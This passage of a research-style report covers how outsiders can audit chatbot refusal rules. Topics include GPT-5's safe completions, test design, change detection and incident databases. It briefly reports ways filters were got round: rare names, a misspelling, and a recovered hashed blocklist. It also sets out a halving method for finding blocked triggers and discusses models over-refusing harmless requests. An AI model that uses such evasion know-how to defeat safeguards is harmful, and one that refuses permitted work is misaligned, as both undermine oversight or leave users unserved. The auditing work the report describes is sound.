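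Trained refusals can be too narrow as well. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) trained an image-generating model to refuse one subject. It refused 89% of plain requests but only 24% of requests that used a rare name for the same thing. They had taught the model that name beforehand, so the experiment shows that such gaps can exist but not how common they are. Classifiers may generalize better from few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) retrained a classifier using one example of each evasion method, expanded with many generated variants. It handled unseen variants better than a word-pattern filter did, with little extra refusal of ordinary requests.

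None of these experiments tested a rule that a company made in response to a real incident, so the spread of an actual fix remains unmeasured. But they do affect what outsiders can infer about motive. Someone at Microsoft had to choose which phrases its image generator would block, so leaving "car accident" unblocked is some evidence of the company's priorities. Companies have less direct control over what a trained refusal covers. If GPT-4.1 began refusing a page on anti-abortion movements along with pages on abortion itself, OpenAI may never have intended it. The breadth of a trained refusal is therefore weak evidence that a company was thinking about harmful variants.

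### Partial answers in GPT-5

Both rates depend on testers being able to tell a refusal from an answer, and OpenAI made this harder with GPT-5. OpenAI trained its earlier models, including o3, either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a failure of this approach in which o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about fireworks material but refused a blunter request for the same information.

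OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond in one of three ways. It answers harmless requests in full. When a full answer would be risky, it gives general guidance without the details that would help someone cause harm, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. Someone who asks how car thieves work, for example, can get a broad overview of well-known methods. When even general guidance would be unsafe, GPT-5 refuses, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

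During training, one automated score rates how safe a response is and another rates how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a dangerous answer that scores 0 for safety gets no reward, however helpful it is. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a partial answer scores 1 and 0.6. The refusal's reward is 0.1 and the partial answer's is 0.6, so training favours the partial answer.

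OpenAI compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe responses more often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so OpenAI also trained two versions of another model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained to give partial answers was safer on ambiguous requests, about as safe on malicious ones, and more helpful on both.

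GPT-5's failures were also less serious. On biology prompts, OpenAI's automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In a test on illicit behaviour, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged 90% of GPT-5's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

Like OpenAI's rules on self-harm, the choice to keep answering fits a concern about harm better than one about embarrassment, though it also serves the company's commercial interests.

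Outsiders can easily count bare refusals. To measure the catch rate of partial answers, they have to decide whether each reply left out the dangerous details, which may take an expert in biology or computer security. Automated judges are an imperfect substitute. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models judge every reply, and their verdicts largely matched on false refusals but often differed on which answers were harmful.

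The false refusal rate also becomes less informative. A biologist who asks a legitimate question and gets only a general overview may not have a useful answer, but most over-refusal tests would count that reply as a success. Searching for stock phrases to detect refusals is even less reliable. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% across harmless and harmful requests, while judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, which refused in a more conversational style, the rate was 7.0% by phrase search and 11.5% according to the judges.

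Other researchers are also moving from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026). If more companies do the same, a rule added after a scandal may make answers vaguer without producing any new refusals to count.

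## How an outsider could reconstruct a refusal list's history

When a new rule only makes a chatbot's answers vaguer, outsiders need old answers to show that anything changed. Yet much of the evidence about blocks in AI products consists of screenshots, letters and files that someone happened to keep. A planned audit could follow six steps:

1. Collect old policies, published prompts and app files.
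2. Write a fixed set of test questions, including harmless controls.
3. Ask each question many times, and record the date and the model version.
4. Watch for changes in the model between rounds.
5. When a question starts to fail, find the words that cause it.
6. Compare the dates of the changes with the dates of incidents.

The first three steps have to begin before an incident, because nobody can go back later and measure what a product used to refuse.

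### Saving what will disappear

App files are the best evidence where they exist. Researchers downloaded YY's list every hour, so they could date each addition. An early copy of GitHub Copilot's extension would have helped date its "q rsqrt" entry. Published prompts are less reliable. Those from xAI left out the instruction that the company later blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

Outsiders could model an archive of chatbot blocks on a collection that Citizen Lab assembled in 2014. Citizen Lab combined 13 lists of sensitive Chinese keywords, the oldest from 2004, and recorded each list's source, year and method. The lists contained 9,054 different keywords in total. The collection also included 3,803 popular but harmless terms, taken from Wikipedia titles, for researchers to use as controls.

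Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer query it, and only saved answers remain. Open-weight models are a partial exception because people can keep a copy, but the copy lacks the filters on the company's own service. Saved answers can also help date a model. OpenAI offered an older version of its moderation classifier under a name that ended only in "latest". Dai and colleagues ran it on texts from an earlier study, got the same results as that study, and so dated the version to July 2024.

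Auditors should save whole replies, because they may later need to change their definition of a refusal. Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used an open-weight Llama model to identify refusals instead of searching for phrases. Auditors can keep using the same copy of such a model for years, whereas a company might change a model on its own servers partway through the audit and create a false trend.

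Auditors should also save any error codes, because with only the text they might mistake a blank reply for a network fault and discard it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) counts empty or safety-flagged replies separately from refusals in the model's own words. Empty or flagged replies made up 9.5% of replies from both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, but none of those from the open-weight models.

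### Choosing the questions

Each sensitive question needs a harmless look-alike and an unrelated control. To test the block on Brian Hood's name, an auditor might ask about the mayor himself, a different Brian Hood and another Australian mayor. If only the first two questions fail, the product is probably blocking the name, but if all three fail, the service is probably faulty.

Repeatedly asking a model the same set of questions can date a new rule to the interval between the last answer and the first refusal. But a fixed set, like AI Watchman's saved pages, misses rules about events that happened after it was compiled. Testing each day's news, as Citizen Lab did on WeChat, finds those rules but often doesn't show when the company added them. An audit therefore needs both a fixed set of questions and new ones, each recorded with the date it was added. It should also keep some questions private,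 because a company could train its model on the public ones.

### False alarms

Suppose an auditor tests ten pages on a subject, and the model has a 2% chance of refusing each one for no lasting reason. The chance of no refusals is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, and the chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or 16.7%. That leaves a 1.6% chance of two or more, which would look like a jump from 0% to at least 20% if an earlier test had found no refusals.

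This is a small risk for one subject, but AI Watchman has 52 categories. If each had ten pages, we would expect about 0.8 false alarms a round (52 × 0.016), or about 22 a year over 26 fortnightly rounds. Many of AI Watchman's categories are larger, so these are not its actual error rates. Still, GPT-5's apparent change on abortion consisted of two refused pages.

The 1.6% figure holds only if refusing one page does not change the chance of refusing another. It probably does, since pages on the same subject share vocabulary and a server fault could affect several at once. If refusals come in clusters, two in the same category will happen by chance more than 1.6% of the time.

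Reruns help because chance refusals seldom repeat. If the true refusal rate for a page is still 2%, 20 reruns will produce three or more refusals only about 0.7% of the time. If the model now refuses the page half the time, 20 reruns will almost always produce at least three. The auditor should spread the reruns over several days, so that a temporary server problem doesn't affect them all, and needs a similar set from before the change for comparison.

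Dai and colleagues estimate that a year of weekly runs on DeepSeek and the two GPT models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in fees, and that repeating every question could multiply this a hundredfold. It is more practical to repeat a small core of questions in every round and save the rest of the budget for following up alarms.

### Noticing that a model has changed

A cheap test can show when to spend that money. Language models write in short pieces of text called tokens, and some services report the log probability of each likely next token. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model. They sent each one the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and asked for one token back. Then they compared the average log probabilities in neighbouring 24-hour windows. At GPT-4.1's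 prices, a year of these checks would cost about 14 cents per endpoint.

They found 37 suspected changes, but none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They published readings from GPT-4.1 taken in August 2025, the month AI Watchman began recording more refusals about Israel, which is some evidence that OpenAI had not altered the model itself. OpenAI could still have added a new filter, because one that looks for particular words would leave the reply to "x" unchanged and go undetected.

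*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text it produces. This is useful because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, supplied log probabilities. With its randomness set to the minimum, a model usually starts every reply to a given input with the same token. The researchers try random inputs three times each to find ones where two tokens are almost tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

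Neither method shows what changed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked several companies about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. A company could also recognise the test and return a stored answer. In September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This made the method more expensive on OpenRouter, though the change may have had nothing to do with monitoring.

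Replacing a model can also raise or lower the refusal rate. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often. Auditors should run the old and new versions side by side while both are available, and treat their results as separate data series.

### Finding the trigger by halving

According to Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), Weibo blocked the English word "potato" because it contains "pot", slang for cannabis. The block had nothing to do with Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, whose Chinese nickname is "little potato", although a journalist discovered it in 2022 shortly after Trudeau had a heated public conversation with Xi Jinping.

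Citizen Lab avoids such mistakes by repeatedly cutting a blocked text in half. Suppose a 1,000-character message contains one unbroken keyword, at characters 611 to 620. The auditor sends characters 1 to 500, and they get through, so the keyword must end later. Characters 1 to 750 are blocked, so it ends somewhere from 501 to 750. Characters 1 to 625 are also blocked, so it ends somewhere from 501 to 625. Each test halves the range, and since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, about ten tests find the keyword's last character.

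The auditor then cuts from the front. Characters 311 to 620 still fail, so the keyword starts at 311 or later, and the auditor can find its first character with about ten such tests. The whole search takes about 20 tests, although the message contains 500,500 possible unbroken extracts.

If the keyword does not trigger the block by itself, the block must depend on other words as well, so the auditor searches the rest of the text for them. A platform's servers sometimes give different results, perhaps because their lists differ slightly, so Citizen Lab also repeats the search twice over about three hours.

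Halving can also link a block to the right incident. Citizen Lab found that Alvin Ng's Chinese name was blocked only because it contains the character for "bridge", which had become sensitive after a protest on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. Without halving, the block would have looked like a reaction to something Ng had done.

The method works much less well on a trained refusal. If each test is right 95% of the time, all 20 will be right only 36% of the time. Running each test five times and taking the majority raises that to about 98%, but takes 100 tests. Cutting a text can also change its meaning, and with it the model's response. A better approach is to keep the question whole and change one detail at a time, as the developer with the table of Canadian cities did when he replaced "immigrants" with "data scientists".

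### Separating harm from coverage

An auditor can easily match blocklist changes to incidents by accident. Suppose 30 incidents fall at random over a year, and the auditor counts any block added in the two weeks after one as a reaction. About two-thirds of the year would then count, so most unrelated changes would look like reactions. To check, the auditor can shift all the incident dates by the same random number of weeks, repeat this many times and count the matches each time. If the real dates don't produce clearly more matches than the shifted ones, the matches are weak evidence that the incidents led to the blocks.

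Choosing the event in advance also helps. In *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies*, Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues tracked WeChat's censorship before, during and after the Communist Party's 19th congress, so they did not have to look for an event to explain a change they had already found.

But even a convincing match does not show whether harm or embarrassment led to the block, because serious incidents usually get more coverage. The auditor should therefore record harm and coverage separately. Raters can use medical, court and regulatory records to score how many people were hurt and how badly, and they should not see the press coverage. The auditor can measure coverage by counting the articles published each day in a fixed set of news outlets.

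| Incident | If harm drives the rules | If embarrassment drives them |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, little coverage | New block | No new block |
| Minor, much coverage | No new block | New block |
| Serious, much coverage | New block | New block |
| Minor, little coverage | No new block | No new block |

Only the first two rows can separate the motives. The auditor has to choose the incidents before checking what the company did, and leave out any that the company did not know about. The auditor also needs to note legal threats and how hard each problem was to fix, since either could explain a difference.

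Suppose a company added blocks after 4 of 20 serious but little-covered incidents and after 12 of 20 minor but widely covered ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. The public record is far from good enough for this comparison. Shane Jones's post about "pro choice" is a rare example of a private warning with a known date, but we can't estimate a rate from one case.

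Researchers could create better evidence by reporting faults themselves. They might find 40 moderately harmful ones, report them all to the company privately, and after a month publicise a random half. Because the half is random, differences in severity would be unlikely to explain a large gap between how the company responds to the publicised faults and how it responds to the rest. If the company fixed all 40 within the month, that would be good evidence that private reports are enough. The researchers would have to exclude any fault that was dangerous to keep quiet or to publicise.

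### What incident databases leave out

An outsider could look for incidents in public databases, but most of them depend on news coverage. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that draws on a service processing more than 150,000 articles a day. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combines 9,705 entries from three databases, each represented by a news article, and warns that they show only what companies, courts, regulators and journalists made public. The comparison needs serious harms that got no coverage, which these databases are least likely to contain.

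The recorded date of an incident can also be much later than the block behind it. *Incident 855* in the AI Incident Database, on the names that ChatGPT would not write, is dated 30 November 2024, but the block on Brian Hood's name dates from the spring of 2023. An auditor who relied on the database's date would look for the cause of that block more than a year too late.

The number of reports on an incident is also an imperfect measure of coverage, because it depends partly on what people chose to submit. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found between 1 and 58 reports on each of 962 incidents in the database, and a handful of contributors had submitted hundreds of reports. Incident 855 has three reports, which don't include the coverage by 404 Media and Techdirt. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the database's founding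 paper, suggested that incidents with more reports were typically more damaging or more sensational, which are the two qualities the auditor is trying to separate.

These databases are more likely to miss some kinds of harm than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that they overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone reports.

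Trends in incident reports over time are also unreliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI produces more reports, while journalists may lose interest in incidents that have become routine. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count combines how often people report harm, how many people use the technology, and how often each use does harm.

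They searched for incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two in 2024 and 12 in 2025. But the estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, apparently mainly because some of the 2025 entries described many people at once, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. A company that publishes such a figure can therefore look thousands of times more dangerous than it did the year before.

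The databases contain little information about how companies responded. Richards and colleagues found that after the AI Incident Database began collecting responses, only 5.8% of new incidents had one recorded. The lack of a recorded response is therefore not evidence that a company did nothing. Court filings, complaints to regulators and researchers' own dated reports would be better sources for cases that got little publicity.

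### Access and the law

Companies sell automated access to their models through APIs, so a project like AI Watchman can pay to query them. Consumer apps are harder to audit, and some of the most revealing blocks, such as ChatGPT's banned names, existed only in those apps. OpenAI's terms of use have prohibited users from extracting output automatically, and a company can close the account of anyone it suspects of probing its safeguards.

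In the United States, breaking a service's terms is not necessarily a crime. The Supreme Court interpreted the main computer crime law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, and the next year the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and testing whether a chatbot will discuss a politician may not count as security research. A company's written promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow published rules would protect them better.

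The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. Such requests could help outsiders study Grok's public replies on X. The law covers only services that the European Commission has designated, so a standalone chatbot may fall outside it.

An outsider would learn little about refusal rules from incident-reporting laws. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. A similar duty covers high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed most of its rules for those until at least December 2027. The Act doesn't require officials to publish the reports. California's frontier AI law and a New York law that starts in 2027 apply to only a handful of developers. They cover catastrophic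 harm, security breaches and loss of control, and they don't require public disclosure either. As of May 2026, the researchers knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

Probably none of these laws would have required Microsoft to report its block on "pro choice" or OpenAI to report its list of names. Even if companies had a much broader duty to report incidents, the reports would not show which rules a company had added afterwards.

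### What a company could publish

If companies published a dated log of changes, much of this reconstruction would be unnecessary. For each change, they could record the subject, the products and countries affected, and whether they had changed a filter, a prompt or the model's training. They could also record whether the change followed an internal test, a private complaint, a press report or an official demand, and when they planned to review it. Separately, companies could publish how often their models refuse harmless requests and keep withdrawn models available to researchers.

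The log should leave out the names of people who have complained, because publishing them would draw attention to the false claims they wanted removed.

Companies can reasonably object that a public list shows people how to evade it. This is a decisive reason to keep some entries secret, such as the code words that people currently use to trade images of child abuse. The objection also has some force for any string filter, since a user who knows the blocked word can misspell it.

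Secrecy is often weak protection, though. Discord users soon found they could write "Microslop" with a zero, and one researcher recovered nearly all of Copilot's hashed words. A secret list mainly stops casual users, which is worthwhile if the blocked material is dangerous. But GitHub could probably have told programmers that Copilot stopped at "man" or "Israel" without creating any danger.

An outsider could begin to reconstruct a list's history before seeing the exact words. A log could record, for example, that a company added seven terms about eating disorders on 3 March after a newspaper report. The company could release the less dangerous terms a year later, and an independent auditor could read the remaining terms in confidence.

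A company could also let auditors check that it had not rewritten its records. Each day it would combine the full list with a long, secret random number and publish a cryptographic hash of the result. Outsiders could guess words on Copilot's list because each word had its own hash, but guessing would not work here because they would also have to guess the random number. The company could later give an auditor the list and the number to recalculate the hash. A match would show that the company had that list on that date, but the auditor would still have to test the product to find out whether it used the list.
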